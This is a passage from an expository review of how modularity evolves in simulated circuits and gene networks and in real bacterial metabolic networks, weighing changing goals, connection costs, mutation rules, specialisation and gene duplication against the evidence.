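When the goal switches to goal 2, s and d swap roles, so the difference quickly approaches 1 and the sum slowly shrinks. If each goal lasts for one time unit, the neglected quantity falls only from 1 to about 0.98 before its own goal returns and restores it. Both quantities stay close to 1, and the matrix stays close to the modular design. If each goal lasts for 200 units, the neglected quantity falls to about 0.02, and the modularity is gone well before the other goal returns. Alternation therefore preserves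 modularity only if the goals change faster than the penalty on the entries destroys it, which takes a time of roughly 1/ε.

The same reasoning holds for larger matrices. When a goal specifies k input-output pairs, each row of the matrix has N − k directions in which only the small cost term acts, so movement in those directions is slow. If the goals together supply N independent pairs, no slow directions remain. In one example with three inputs, the best matrix for a fixed goal has a cost of 3.7ε and the modular matrix has a cost of 5ε, but alternating goals lead quickly to the modular one. If the goals then stop changing, modularity decays over a time of about 1/ε.

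Goals chosen at random usually have no solution in common. When evolution alternates between two such goals, the matrix stays between their solutions and does badly at both, which Kashtan and colleagues call evolutionary confusion. Occasionally two non-modular goals do share a solution, and evolution finds it quickly, but that solution is not modular. Changing goals therefore favour whatever structure satisfies all the goals, and that structure is modular when all the goals divide into the same separate subproblems.

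The model differs from the simulations in two important ways. The first is how it measures speed. Kashtan, Noor and Alon counted the generations until a population solved its goal, whereas the 2009 model measures the time until the matrix reaches its final form. Under a fixed goal, the model's organism gives nearly the right output almost immediately, and most of the "convergence time" is spent reducing the model's cost term. The 2009 paper compares this slow phase to the plateaus in the simulations. The comparison is reasonable, but the model has no false peaks and no long search for a first working solution.

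The second concerns whether the goals need to change. One matrix can satisfy both goals, so presenting them at the same time would give the same modular result, as Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge. No logic circuit with a single output can compute both the AND and the OR versions, so the circuits had to be rewired at every switch. In a variant of the matrix model that is closer to the circuits, the two goals have the same block structure but need slightly different numbers inside one block. The matrix becomes modular and then adjusts slightly whenever the goal changes, provided that each goal lasts long enough for the adjustment but not so long that the modularity decays.

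### Later tests

Other groups have confirmed the basic contrast. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, reran the retina task with their own evolutionary algorithm. After 25,000 generations of selection for performance alone under a fixed goal, the networks had a median Q of 0.18, and the left and right inputs didn't fall into separate modules in any of the 50 runs. Alternating goals raised modularity substantially, though the effect was weaker when the goals changed slowly, as the 2009 model would predict. They also searched directly for good networks of every kind and found some that performed perfectly at low, medium and high modularity. Modular solutions are evidently possible under a fixed goal, but selection for performance alone doesn't favor them.

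They also measured how long networks that evolved under a fixed goal took to adapt to a new one. Networks that already solved the AND version of the retina task perfectly needed a median of 65 generations to solve the OR version perfectly, and those switching from OR to AND needed more than 200. Kashtan and Alon's circuits, which evolved under alternating goals, took about five generations to adapt, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

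Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, tested whether greater efficiency alone could cause modules to evolve under a fixed goal. Earlier work had found that large modular networks are slightly more efficient than non-modular ones. In simulations where the wiring could evolve, that advantage was not enough to produce modularity.

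The claim that changing goals speed up evolution has weaker support. Xiao's (2009) University of Montana master's thesis, *Testing the effect of varying environments on the speed of evolution*, compared fixed and switching goals on two standard test problems with three evolutionary algorithms. On the first, the NK model, in which the contribution of each of N genes depends on K others, evolution was faster under fixed goals. On the second, switching helped one simple algorithm at some problem sizes, but the other results favoured fixed goals or were inconclusive. In *Guided evolution of in silico microbial populations in complex environments*, Mozhayskiy and Tagkopoulos (2012) sped up the evolution of simulated microbes by leading them through a series of increasingly complex environments. They stress that the rate can rise or fall, depending on how similar and how complex the environments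 are.

Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test so far in *The variability of evolvability*. They used 105 pairs of environments, whereas most earlier studies, they point out, used only one. Each simulated organism was a row of cells that shared one gene network, and its gene activity formed a two-dimensional pattern as it developed. Fitness depended on how closely this pattern matched a target. The two targets in a pair came from the same simple rule applied to different starting rows, so a population could in principle match both targets by evolving that rule.

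Changing the target had no consistent effect on the highest fitness that populations reached, raising it for some pairs of targets and lowering it for others. A close study of 15 pairs found that when change helped, evolution towards one target tended to leave the population at the foot of a slope leading to the other. When change hurt, the population could end up on a wide, low plateau in the new landscape, which was a worse starting point than a random population would have had. Bursts of random mutation, which can also free a population from a trap, gave a more reliable benefit than changing the target did, but the pairs that gained most from these bursts were not those that gained most from changing targets. Escape from traps therefore can't fully explain the effects of changing goals.

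Evolvability, the capacity to reach useful new designs through a few small changes, did not reliably increase either. In two of the 15 pairs, the share of mutated offspring that did better than their parent just after a switch grew over time, much as one would expect in Kashtan and Alon's circuits. In two others, the populations found gene networks that could produce either target depending on the starting row, so they no longer needed to evolve when the target changed. Populations with changing targets did generally have higher average fitness and tolerate mutations better. Petak and colleagues did not study modularity, so their results do not contradict the finding that modular goals produce modular circuits. They do suggest that a few hand-picked pairs of goals are not enough to support general claims about speed or adaptability.

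Results from laboratory evolution are similarly mixed. *Change accelerates stalled evolution*, from the Dutch research institute AMOLF, describes experiments by Sander Tans's group on a protein that regulates sugar metabolism in *E. coli*. Evolution stalls when no single mutation brings an improvement, and the group showed that a variable environment can restart it. This supports the idea that change frees populations from traps, but the evidence comes from one protein rather than a network. In *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution*, Boyer, Hérissant and Sherlock (2021) switched microbes between two growth conditions at different rates. They found that switching could speed up or slow adaptation, depending on the rate and the order of the conditions.

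### Do natural goals change in this way?

An obvious objection is that the experimenters chose the goals, knowing that both contained the same two XORs, and switched between the goals every 20 generations. The theory can explain modularity in organisms only if natural environments often present the same subproblems in new combinations.

Kashtan and Alon offered two examples. One is chemotaxis, in which bacteria swim towards food. The food worth pursuing changes from place to place, but the bacterium always has to detect a chemical, determine whether its concentration is rising and control its motors accordingly. The other is embryonic development, in which different tissues need many of the same basic processes, such as signalling between cells, in different combinations. In his doctoral thesis, Kashtan gives eating, moving and mating as functions that organisms need repeatedly in different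 combinations.

These examples make it plausible that subproblems recur, but they differ from the simulations. The logic circuits had to mutate each time the goal changed, whereas a bacterium can carry receptors for several foods at once, and an embryo's tissues all develop from one genome within a single lifetime. Selection then favours a design that can handle all the foods or produce all the tissues. Such a design is closer to the linear model, where one matrix satisfies every goal, or to the gene networks in Petak and colleagues' study that could produce either pattern. It may still be modular, as the linear model shows, but ease of rewiring would not be the reason.

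How often the goals have to change depends on how quickly modularity decays between changes. In the circuits, modularity decayed within tens of generations when selection also rewarded small size. A bacterium that divides every hour goes through 20 generations in less than a day, so its environment could easily change often enough. For an animal with a generation time of 25 years, 20 generations take 500 years. Its environment certainly changes over that time, but it is much harder to say whether the same few subproblems return. Slower changes would be enough if the pressure against modularity were weaker, but nobody has measured that pressure in most organisms.

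Researchers disagree about how serious the objection is. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* lists modularly varying goals as one of two explanations whose conditions organisms may encounter especially often. Clune and colleagues call them the leading hypothesis, but consider it unclear how many natural environments change modularly, or change fast enough to matter. Kashtan and colleagues make the testable prediction that organisms and molecules in constant surroundings should gradually lose their modular structure. They also describe an evolved system's modularity as an internal representation of modularity in the world. If so, how modular we should expect a system to be depends largely on whether the problems it has faced divide into separate parts.

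## Other causes of modularity in models of evolution

Some parts of organisms are modular even though the demands on them seem constant. For example, the genes that divide a fly's body into segments form a network that works largely on its own, and they seem to do similar jobs in a wide range of species. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, think the demands on a fly's segments are unlikely to still fluctuate in the way needed to keep this network separate. If they are right, modularly varying goals cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers have simulated several other possible causes, all of which can work under a constant goal.

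### A cost on connections

Animals must build, maintain and power every connection in their nervous systems, and signals take longer to travel along longer connections. Since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899, neuroscientists have suggested that selection for fewer, shorter connections might make brains modular as a side effect. The closest test of this idea before 2013 used networks that learned but did not evolve, and its result did not hold up with other learning methods.

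Clune and colleagues tested the idea in simulated evolution, using the AND version of the retina task as a fixed goal. Selection favoured performance alone in half of the runs, and both performance and a low connection cost in the other half. The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. The inputs and the output had fixed positions, and the computer placed the remaining nodes to minimise this sum.

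Squaring the lengths heavily penalizes mixing information from the two sides early on. The eight inputs lie in a row at positions −3.5, −2.5 and so on up to 3.5. If we count only horizontal distances and ignore a node's other connections, the best position for a node that reads the two leftmost inputs is −3, halfway between them, where the squared lengths add up to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The best position for a node that reads the leftmost and rightmost inputs is 0, where they add up to 3.5² + 3.5² = 24.5.

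Clune and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly compared two networks, rather than subtracting the cost from the performance score. Three-quarters of these comparisons used only performance. The rest used both measures, and a network won outright only if it was at least as good on both and better on one. If one network had a lower cost and the other performed better, the algorithm chose the one whose combination of scores was rarer in the population. Cost therefore had the most influence among networks that performed equally well.

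After 25,000 generations the two sets of runs differed greatly:

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node solving the left half and another the right | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
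| Generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues suggest that the connection cost improved performance, despite being an additional constraint, because networks with fewer connections have fewer values to tune. They also found that, without the cost, many populations stayed among high-cost designs with little modularity, which did not include the best solutions. The faster adaptation, measured in extra runs that started from networks that already performed perfectly, is harder to interpret. The cost remained in force after the goal changed, so modular wiring may not have been the only reason for the faster adaptation.

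Several controls support the main result. Replacing the connection cost with a random number did not raise modularity, so having a second objective does not by itself explain the effect. Counting connections instead of measuring their lengths gave similar results, as did shuffling the positions of the inputs (Q = 0.35), so geometry cannot explain the whole effect. In another task, made up of five separate XOR problems, networks with a connection cost developed separate modules in nearly every run, and networks without one almost never did.

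A fixed goal with a connection cost produced about as much modularity as alternating goals did at their most effective. Combining the cost with alternating goals produced more modularity than either alone. The cost also kept modularity high when the goals changed too slowly for alternation to have much effect.

A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that a connection cost also leads to hierarchy, in which small modules combine into larger ones. Without the cost, hierarchy did not evolve even when the task was hierarchical. To find out why, Mengistu and colleagues generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, without evolving them or testing their performance. Networks with few connections tended to be hierarchical, while those with many did not. Selecting for fewer connections thus moves a population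 toward the kinds of networks in which hierarchy is common.

### How much of the effect is sparseness?

Clune and colleagues reported Q without normalising it, and sparse networks tend to have a high Q even when their connections are random. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (Espinosa-Soto, 2018) illustrates this with random networks of ten nodes. The average Q was 0.28 for networks with 20 connections and 0.14 for those with 50. After normalisation, both averages were close to zero.

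Part of the rise in Q from 0.18 to 0.42 may therefore have come from having fewer connections. A connection cost also raised Q, though to a lower level, on a version of the retina task that does not divide into subproblems, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were black. Having fewer connections may explain part of that rise too. But sparseness alone would not put the left and right inputs into separate modules in 56% of runs, or produce nodes that solve exactly one half of the task, so these results are better evidence for functional modularity than Q is.

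Espinosa-Soto then tested the role of sparseness by simulating the evolution of gene networks and analysing the wiring of real ones. Real gene networks were more modular than random networks with the same number of interactions, so sparseness is not enough to explain their modularity. It is not necessary either, because modules could also evolve in dense networks. However, sparseness strengthened the effect of other kinds of selection that favoured modules, which agrees with the finding that connection costs and changing goals work better together.

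### Is the cost large enough?

Connection costs may not explain modularity throughout biology. If they strongly constrained evolution, connections should use a large share of an organism's resources. That is plausible for the human brain, but a bacterium needs few copies of each signalling molecule, so making them takes few resources. The mechanism also seems to work only within a narrow range of costs, because too small a cost has no effect and too large a cost removes useful connections. Yet modularity appears at many scales in nearly all known organisms.

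Even a small connection cost can matter, though. When several designs work equally well, a slight saving can decide which one spreads, especially in populations as large as those of bacteria. Clune and colleagues also hypothesize costs other than energy: a gene has limited room for the proteins that regulate it, a protein has limited surface on which to bind others, and extra connections in a signalling pathway might delay a critical response. The best evidence that selection reduces connection costs, however, comes from nervous systems and blood vessels.

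The results under a fixed goal held even when the algorithm considered cost in every comparison instead of one in four. But this algorithm never let a lower-cost network win outright against one that performed better, which removes much of the danger of an excessive cost. In nature, cost and performance both affect the number of surviving offspring, so a large enough reduction in cost can outweigh a loss of performance.

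Physical distance may also matter at more scales than wiring does. Muscle cells have to lie together for their forces to add up, and cells that digest food have to be near it. These needs explain why an organ's cells sit together, but not why each cell does only one of the body's jobs.

### Mutations that multiply

In most simulations of evolution, a mutation adds a random number to the strength of an interaction. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) argues that real mutations come closer to multiplying the strength by a random number. A mutation in a protein changes the energy of its binding to a target, and the energy changes from separate mutations roughly add up. Binding strength depends exponentially on this energy, so the mutations' effects on strength multiply.

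Friedlander and colleagues' simplest example has two interaction strengths, x and y, and the goal is x + y = 1. Every point on a line satisfies this goal, including (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). Suppose that one kind of mutation adds or subtracts 0.05, and that another multiplies by 0.9 or 1.1:

| Value of y | After adding or subtracting 0.05 | After multiplying by 0.9 or 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.45 or 0.55 |
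| 0.01 | −0.04 or 0.06 | 0.009 or 0.011 |

The two kinds of mutation have the same effect on a value of 0.5. But going from 0.01 back to 0.5 takes ten upward steps by addition and about 41 by multiplication. A population with multiplicative mutations drifts along the line until x or y is close to zero, and then has difficulty moving away. The other number stays near 1, because the goal requires it. In the simulations, populations with additive mutations spread out along the whole line, while those with multiplicative mutations gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two solutions that need only one interaction.

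Multiplication can also shrink values on average. If a mutation is equally likely to multiply a value by 0.5 or by 1.5, one mutation of each kind turns 1 into 0.75. This asymmetry helps make interactions sparse but isn't essential, since they also became sparse when mutations were equally likely to multiply or divide a value by the same factor.

A sparse network need not be modular, because its few interactions may run between any of its parts. Friedlander and colleagues therefore studied a larger model in which signals act on regulatory proteins, which act on genes. The matrix B contains the effect of each signal on each protein, and the matrix A contains the effect of each protein on each gene. The product AB is the overall effect of the signals on the genes, and the goal is for AB to equal a given matrix G.

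A goal is modular in this model if each group of signals should affect only its own group of genes. In the simplest case, signal 1 should affect only gene 1 and signal 2 only gene 2. The obvious solution gives each signal its own protein. But the following interactions also work perfectly:

A = [2, 1; 1, 1] and B = [1, −1; −1, 2], so AB = [1, 0; 0, 1]

Signal 1 raises protein 1 and lowers protein 2, each by one unit. Both proteins activate gene 2 equally, so the two effects on it cancel. The system's behaviour divides into two parts even though every possible interaction is present and neither protein can be assigned to a single signal.

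Tangled solutions like this vastly outnumber modular ones, and simulations with additive mutations produced tangled ones. Multiplicative mutations led to modular matrices that performed equally well, with no change in the goal and no penalty for interactions. Doubling the size of the matrices only slightly more than doubled the time modularity took to evolve.

The result depends on the goal being modular. When every signal had to affect every gene, multiplicative mutations still removed as many interactions as possible but did not produce separate modules. With three signals, three proteins and three genes, for example, 6 of the 18 interactions fell to nearly zero. Selection also must not be too strict, or populations cannot escape the non-modular solutions they find first. Additive mutations can also produce sparse networks if interactions can never be negative, but real genes both activate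 and repress each other.

A result from Clune and colleagues may seem to conflict with this. They made mutations that removed connections ten times as likely as mutations that added them, and the networks became neither sparser nor more modular. But in their model mutations changed connection strengths by addition, so weak connections did not tend to stay weak. Together, the two results suggest that a bias towards losing connections is not enough by itself, and that how mutations act on weak interactions matters. This will be hard to check in organisms. Friedlander and colleagues could think of no way to compare the two mutation rules outside computer simulations and experiments with electronic or mechanical systems.

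### One network with several jobs

A gene network often has to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of the body. In the plant *Arabidopsis*, for example, some genes pattern both the growing tips that make leaves and those that make flowers, while others are active only in the flower-making tips. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner tested whether this specialisation makes networks modular.

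The study simulated the evolution of 200 populations of ten-gene networks. Each gene was either active (+1) or inactive (−1), and became active if the combined influence of its regulators was positive. For the first 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one activity pattern, I. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce both pattern I and a new pattern, II, from different starting states. Five genes had the same activity in both patterns, and the other five differed.

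Modularity rose in most populations. In one example, Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39. A normalised score also rose, from −0.1 to 0.7, so sparseness does not explain the change. The five constant genes formed one module and the five switching genes another.

The model's arithmetic shows why. Let a be the push that a gene receives from its own group towards the state it should have in pattern I, and let b be the push towards that state from the other group. When the network changes to pattern II, the push from the other group reverses relative to the state that the gene now needs. For a constant gene this is because the other group switches, and for a switching gene it is because the other group does not. The gene is right in both patterns only if

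a + b > 0 and a − b > 0, which means that a > |b|

If a gene has two helpful links from its own group and one from the other group, its inputs add up to 3 in pattern I and 1 in pattern II, so the gene is right both times. With one link from its own group and two from the other, the totals are 3 and −1, so the gene is wrong in pattern II. Some links between groups can remain if they are weaker in total than the links from the gene's own group, or if they cancel out. The scoring also tested whether networks reached the right pattern after random disturbances to their starting states, which further favored removing links that interfere.

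When all ten genes had to switch, modularity did not rise, although networks that produced both patterns still evolved. This makes sense because reversing every gene in the model also reverses every influence, so a network that can hold a pattern can usually hold the reverse pattern too. There are also no separate groups of genes whose influences need to be kept apart.

Adding a third pattern divided the genes into more, smaller groups, and modularity rose again. Populations then evolved a fourth pattern much faster if it combined the existing states of two modules than if it was random.

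This explanation suits embryos better than changing goals do, because it gives modules a use even when one genome has to meet all the demands at once. Modules keep one job from disrupting another. Because the demands are permanent, the modularity lasted for at least 10,000 further generations, whereas Kashtan and Alon's circuits could quickly lose theirs once their goals stopped changing.

Günter Wagner and others had earlier made a similar proposal. If selection favours a change in one trait while keeping others constant, genes that affect both the changing trait and the constant ones will hinder the change, so selection should make the traits more genetically independent. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner find this very plausible, but report that population-genetic models of it did not produce more modularity, possibly because the models oversimplified how genes affect traits.

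### Modules as a by-product of copying

Modularity might also arise without being useful. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* distinguishes explanations in which modularity brings an advantage from those in which it is a side effect of how evolution proceeds. Gene duplication, which Jacob considered the main source of new proteins, is the best-known process that might produce modularity as a side effect.

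Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde argued in 2008 that gene duplication, followed by mutations that remove some links and add others, can make cellular networks modular without any selection for modularity. Suppose protein A binds to protein C. If the gene for A duplicates, its copy also binds to C. If the gene for C then duplicates, each version of A binds to each version of C, so one link has become four, all within a small group of proteins.

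Wang and Zhang (2007), in *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks*, asked whether the modules in a real network have functions. They studied a map of which yeast proteins bind to each other. Its modularity score, Q, was about 0.66, compared with an average of 0.55 for randomly rewired versions. Some of the links came from experiments that identify a cluster of proteins but not which ones touch, and the methods for filling in the missing links can create artificial modules. Without those links, Q was 0.65 and the random average was 0.58. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance.

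But the modules hardly matched the proteins' functions. Sharing a broad function explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether two proteins shared a module. The yeast modules also resembled those of the fruit fly no more than chance would predict. Wang and Zhang then simulated a network growing by duplication, without selection for modularity, and it became more modular than expected. They suggest that the modules in the yeast map may have no biological significance. That conclusion may be too strong, because such maps omit many real interactions and include some false ones, which would hide a real match between modules and functions. But the study shows that a network can be much more modular than chance even when its modules are a poor guide to what its parts do.

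Duplication can also supply the parts for functional modules. In *Emergence and Maintenance of Functional Modules in Signaling Pathways*, Soyer (2007) simulated a simple pathway in which one receptor responded to two signals and activated two output proteins equally. Throughout the simulation, selection favoured pathways in which each signal activated a different output. Modular pathways, with a separate route for each signal, appeared within a few generations. They could not evolve without duplication, because the pathway needed a second receptor. Modules emerged even when selection rewarded pathways only for responding to both signals, whether or not the responses were separate.

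Keeping the modules was harder. They survived if new interactions mostly brought in proteins from outside the pathway, but when new interactions often formed between proteins already in it, non-modular pathways that worked equally well replaced the modular ones. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, object more generally that by-product accounts may explain how modules first appear but not why they persist when better non-modular designs exist. They also cite evidence that most gene-regulating proteins in *E. coli* came from other bacteria rather than from duplication.

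Lorenz and colleagues describe a proposal that taking up foreign DNA could favour modularity in bacteria, because a bacterium with a modular genome can use this DNA with less disruption to its other functions and so benefits more from useful genes. In another model they review, selection for networks that remain stable after disturbances also produced modules, because a module can stop a disturbance from spreading.

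### Where the explanations disagree

The proposed causes make different predictions about when modularity should appear:

| Cause | The goal stays fixed | Connections are free | The task does not divide into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularly varying goals | Little modularity evolves, and existing modularity decays | Modularity can evolve | No modularity |
| Connection cost | Modularity evolves | No effect | Q rises somewhat, perhaps only because the network is sparse |
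| Multiplicative mutations | Modularity evolves if the goal is modular | Modularity evolves | The network becomes sparse but not modular |
| Specialisation | Modularity evolves if one network needs overlapping activity patterns | Modularity evolves, but less strongly than in sparse networks | No modularity if all the genes switch together |
| Duplication | Modularity can evolve, but may not last | Modularity can evolve | The wiring can be modular without matching any functions |

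The last column matters most for component-wise explanation. Connection costs and duplication can raise Q even when there is no division of labour to find. With the other three causes, modules depend on some division in the task, so finding the modules should also reveal something about what they do. A researcher cannot tell from a high Q alone which of these situations applies.

A penalty for each connection favours modularity, but in Soyer's simulations a high penalty for each additional protein prevented it, because the pathway could not grow large enough to divide into modules. An organism under pressure to use less of everything will therefore not necessarily become modular.

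These causes are compatible, and one may help another get started. Selection for fast adaptation cannot favour modules until a population has enough modularity to affect how fast it adapts. Clune and colleagues suggest that connection costs could provide this initial modularity, which changing goals could then increase. Changing goals may need this help, since *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that they have failed to produce modularity in some types of network.

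Individual cases in nature rarely show which explanation is right. According to *Evolution of Modularity*, the ribosome lacks clear modules because the demands on it hardly vary. This fits the theory of varying goals, but the ribosome also does essentially one job, so specialisation would not predict modules either. Bacteria in changeable habitats have goals that change over time, but each bacterium also needs several patterns of gene activity, one for each set of conditions. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner point out that either explanation could therefore account for more modular networks in such bacteria.

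## Comparisons across living species

Kashtan and Alon's simulations suggest that changing conditions maintain modularity and constant ones let it decay. If so, species from changeable habitats should be more modular than species from stable ones. Researchers have mostly tested this prediction on metabolic networks, the chemical reactions that turn a cell's nutrients into energy and building materials. Proteins called enzymes drive these reactions, and biologists can work out roughly which enzymes a species has from its genome. This lets them map the network, with some gaps, even for a species that nobody has studied closely in the laboratory.

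### Bacteria in stable and changeable habitats

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, took the networks of 117 species from KEGG, a public database. They sorted the species into six classes and ranked the classes by how much they thought conditions vary in each:

| Class, from least to most variable | Where the bacteria live | Species |
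|---|---|---|
| Obligate | Only in or on a host | 35 |
| Specialised | Special environments such as marine thermal vents | 5 |
| Aquatic | Fresh water or the sea, without a host | 4 |
| Facultative | Free, but often with a host | 42 |
| Multiple | Several very different environments | 28 |
| Terrestrial | Soil | 3 |

Each node in a network was a metabolite (a chemical that the cell makes or uses), and each link was a reaction that turns one metabolite into another. Parter and colleagues left out water, the energy carrier ATP and a few others because they take part in so many reactions that they would link almost all the metabolites to one another. They then calculated Qm, the modularity score that corrects for network size and chance.

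Obligate bacteria had the lowest Qm, specialised and aquatic bacteria came next, and the other three classes had the highest. The correlation between a species' habitat rank and its Qm was 0.63. Since 105 of the 117 species are in the obligate, facultative or multiple classes, this correlation mainly reflects the difference between obligate bacteria and the other two groups. Three soil species are too few to show whether bacteria from the most variable habitat are the most modular.

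Networks from variable habitats were also larger, which matters because Qm may not correct for size completely. Parter and colleagues first shrank every network to 60 metabolites by contracting chains and loops and removing dead ends, and the correlation hardly changed, at 0.59. When they instead controlled for size statistically, the correlation fell to 0.24. Based on the squared correlations, habitat rank alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in Qm, but for only about 6% of what is left after allowing for size. The second check seems more informative, because a network reduced from 400 metabolites to 60 may keep some of the features that came with being large.

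A comparison within species avoids some of these difficulties. Every bacterium needs energy in every environment, so producing energy is close to a fixed goal, whereas the need to make a particular amino acid changes with the food supply. The energy part of the network is less modular than the parts that make amino acids or vitamins, as the theory predicts. But many other pathways begin or end in energy metabolism, so it would probably have many outside links even if its goals had varied.

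### How *Buchnera* merged two pathways

*Buchnera* is a bacterium that lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids. Its close relative *E. coli* moves between the mammalian gut and the outside world, so comparing the two can show what happened when *Buchnera*'s lineage settled into a constant habitat.

*E. coli* has two separate pathways from a compound called PRPP to another called AICAR. One is part of making the amino acid histidine, and the other is part of making purines, which are components of DNA. The separation is useful because the bacterium needs only one of the pathways when it can absorb histidine or purines from its surroundings. *Buchnera* has to make histidine all the time because its host depends on that supply. It can therefore make purines from the AICAR produced by the histidine pathway, without a separate route. Parter and colleagues describe the result as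 a single module in which many genes serve both functions.

This resembles the decay of modularity in simulations after the goal stopped changing, and it shows that a real organism can lose the separation between two jobs. The route seems to have been different, though. The simulated designs gained useful connections between modules, while *Buchnera* lost most of the genes its free-living ancestors had. Losing a redundant route to AICAR could have been enough to make purine production depend on the histidine pathway, without any selection for a better-performing tangled design. The cause makes little difference to someone trying to explain the cell, because disabling the histidine pathway in *Buchnera* would disrupt purine production either way.

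### How much is due to size?

In *The evolution of modularity in bacterial metabolic networks* (2008), Kreimer, Borenstein and colleagues surveyed the networks of more than 300 bacterial species, treating enzymes as nodes and linking two enzymes wherever the product of one is the raw material of the other. Network size was a major determinant of modularity. Habitat also seemed to matter. Bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells and pathogens restricted to mammals had low modularity scores, while pathogens that alternate between two kinds of host, such as insects and mammals, had relatively high ones. Bacteria that had acquired more genes from other species also had more modular networks.

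Kreimer and colleagues also reconstructed the networks of ancestral bacteria and found that modularity tended to decline from ancestors to descendants. They attributed the decline to specialisation in narrower niches and to the addition of reactions at the edges of the network. The first explanation fits the theory of varying goals, but the second does not involve varying goals at all. The evidence for the trend also depends on inferring the enzymes of extinct bacteria from those of their living descendants.

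Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, examined the effect of network size more closely, using 1,021 species of bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants). In enzyme networks, the correlation between the number of enzymes and normalised modularity was 0.85, so the normalisation had not removed the effect of size. This may be partly because metabolic networks contain many long chains of reactions, and a chain's Q rises with its length.

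Zhou and Nakhleh found higher modularity in more variable habitats, but species in those habitats also had more enzymes. To separate the two, they grouped species by number of enzymes, in steps of 30, and looked for an effect of habitat within each group. Only four of the 16 groups with enough species to test showed a significant effect. They concluded that most of the apparent influence of habitat may disappear after controlling for the number of enzymes. Habitat may still have some influence, since chance alone would produce only about one significant result in 16 tests, and dividing the species into small groups makes a real effect harder to detect.

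One other comparison supports the original theory. Bacteria that can live with or without oxygen were more modular than those that always need it, although the two groups did not differ significantly in their number of enzymes. The ability to live either way is at least a cleaner measure of variable conditions than a general habitat label.

### What newer data changed

When Zhou and Nakhleh used metabolites as the nodes, as Parter and colleagues had, they found no clear association between habitat and modularity. They could not tell whether their result differed from Parter and colleagues' because of how they built the networks, how they searched for the highest Q, or their use of a newer release of the database.

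Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, set out to find the reason. He analysed 115 of the original 117 species with the original habitat classes, first with an early version of the reaction data and then with the latest one:

| | Early reaction data | Latest reaction data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of habitat variability with Qm | 0.31 (p = 0.0008) | −0.03 (p = 0.78) |
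| Correlation of gene transfer between species with Qm | 0.41 (p = 0.00005) | 0.15 (p = 0.15) |

Both columns used the same species and method, so the correlation must have disappeared because the reaction data changed. In the typical species, the update added about 48% more metabolites and 62% more links, and kept nearly everything in the old networks.

In bacteria from variable habitats, new links more often joined metabolites that were already in the network, whereas in obligate bacteria they more often came with new metabolites, as whole stretches of pathway that the old data had missed. These two kinds of addition have opposite effects on modularity. Two triangles joined by a single link have a Q of 0.36. Adding a second link between them lowers Q to 0.25, whereas attaching a third triangle by a single link raises it to 0.48. Qm corrects for some of this, but it still fell most in the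 species from variable habitats, and it fell further the more a species' new links joined old metabolites. Takemoto presents this account as speculation, and the newer networks are still incomplete, so another update could change the answer again.

Missing data may not be the full explanation either. Even with the early data, Takemoto's correlation was only about half the size of the one in the original study, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable. He linked two compounds only where carbon atoms pass from one to the other, which the original study did not do. Zhou and Nakhleh used enzymes as the nodes and still found the association between habitat and modularity in almost the same set of species, with data from about the same time as Takemoto's, so the result depends on the choice of nodes.

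The results for oxygen show the same problem more starkly. Bacteria that need oxygen were more modular than those that live without it in Zhou and Nakhleh's enzyme networks, but slightly less modular in Takemoto's metabolite networks, which were based on 383 species. But both studies found low modularity in bacteria from very hot places, probably because fewer enzymes work at high temperatures. This explanation again has little to do with how often conditions change.

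The habitat classes are another source of error. Zhou and Nakhleh note that biologists often describe the smallest species in the facultative class, *B. burgdorferi*, as obligate, and that the second-largest "obligate" species, *R. baltica*, lives freely in the sea. Takemoto thinks the classes may not reflect how much natural habitats vary, and he does not take his result as proof that variability has no effect. The classes also don't measure whether conditions vary modularly. In the simulations, goals that changed at random produced no modules, so a habitat could be highly variable without favouring modularity.

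### Flies, mammals and shared ancestry

Related species share inherited traits, so it is easy to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose that ten symbiotic bacteria with low modularity all descend from one symbiotic ancestor. If modularity fell only once, they are one case of a constant habitat reducing modularity, not ten. Parter and colleagues reported that close relatives were only slightly more alike in modularity than distant ones, which eases this concern but does not show how many independent changes contributed to their correlation.

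The standard remedy is to compare differences between related lineages instead of the species themselves. If species A and B have trait values x_A and x_B, and the branches leading to them from their common ancestor have lengths t_A and t_B, the contrast between them is

(x_A − x_B) / √(t_A + t_B)

Lineages that have been apart longer will have drifted further apart by chance, and dividing by the square root corrects for this. One calculates these contrasts throughout the family tree, for both habitat and modularity, and checks whether lineages that moved into more variable habitats also became more modular.

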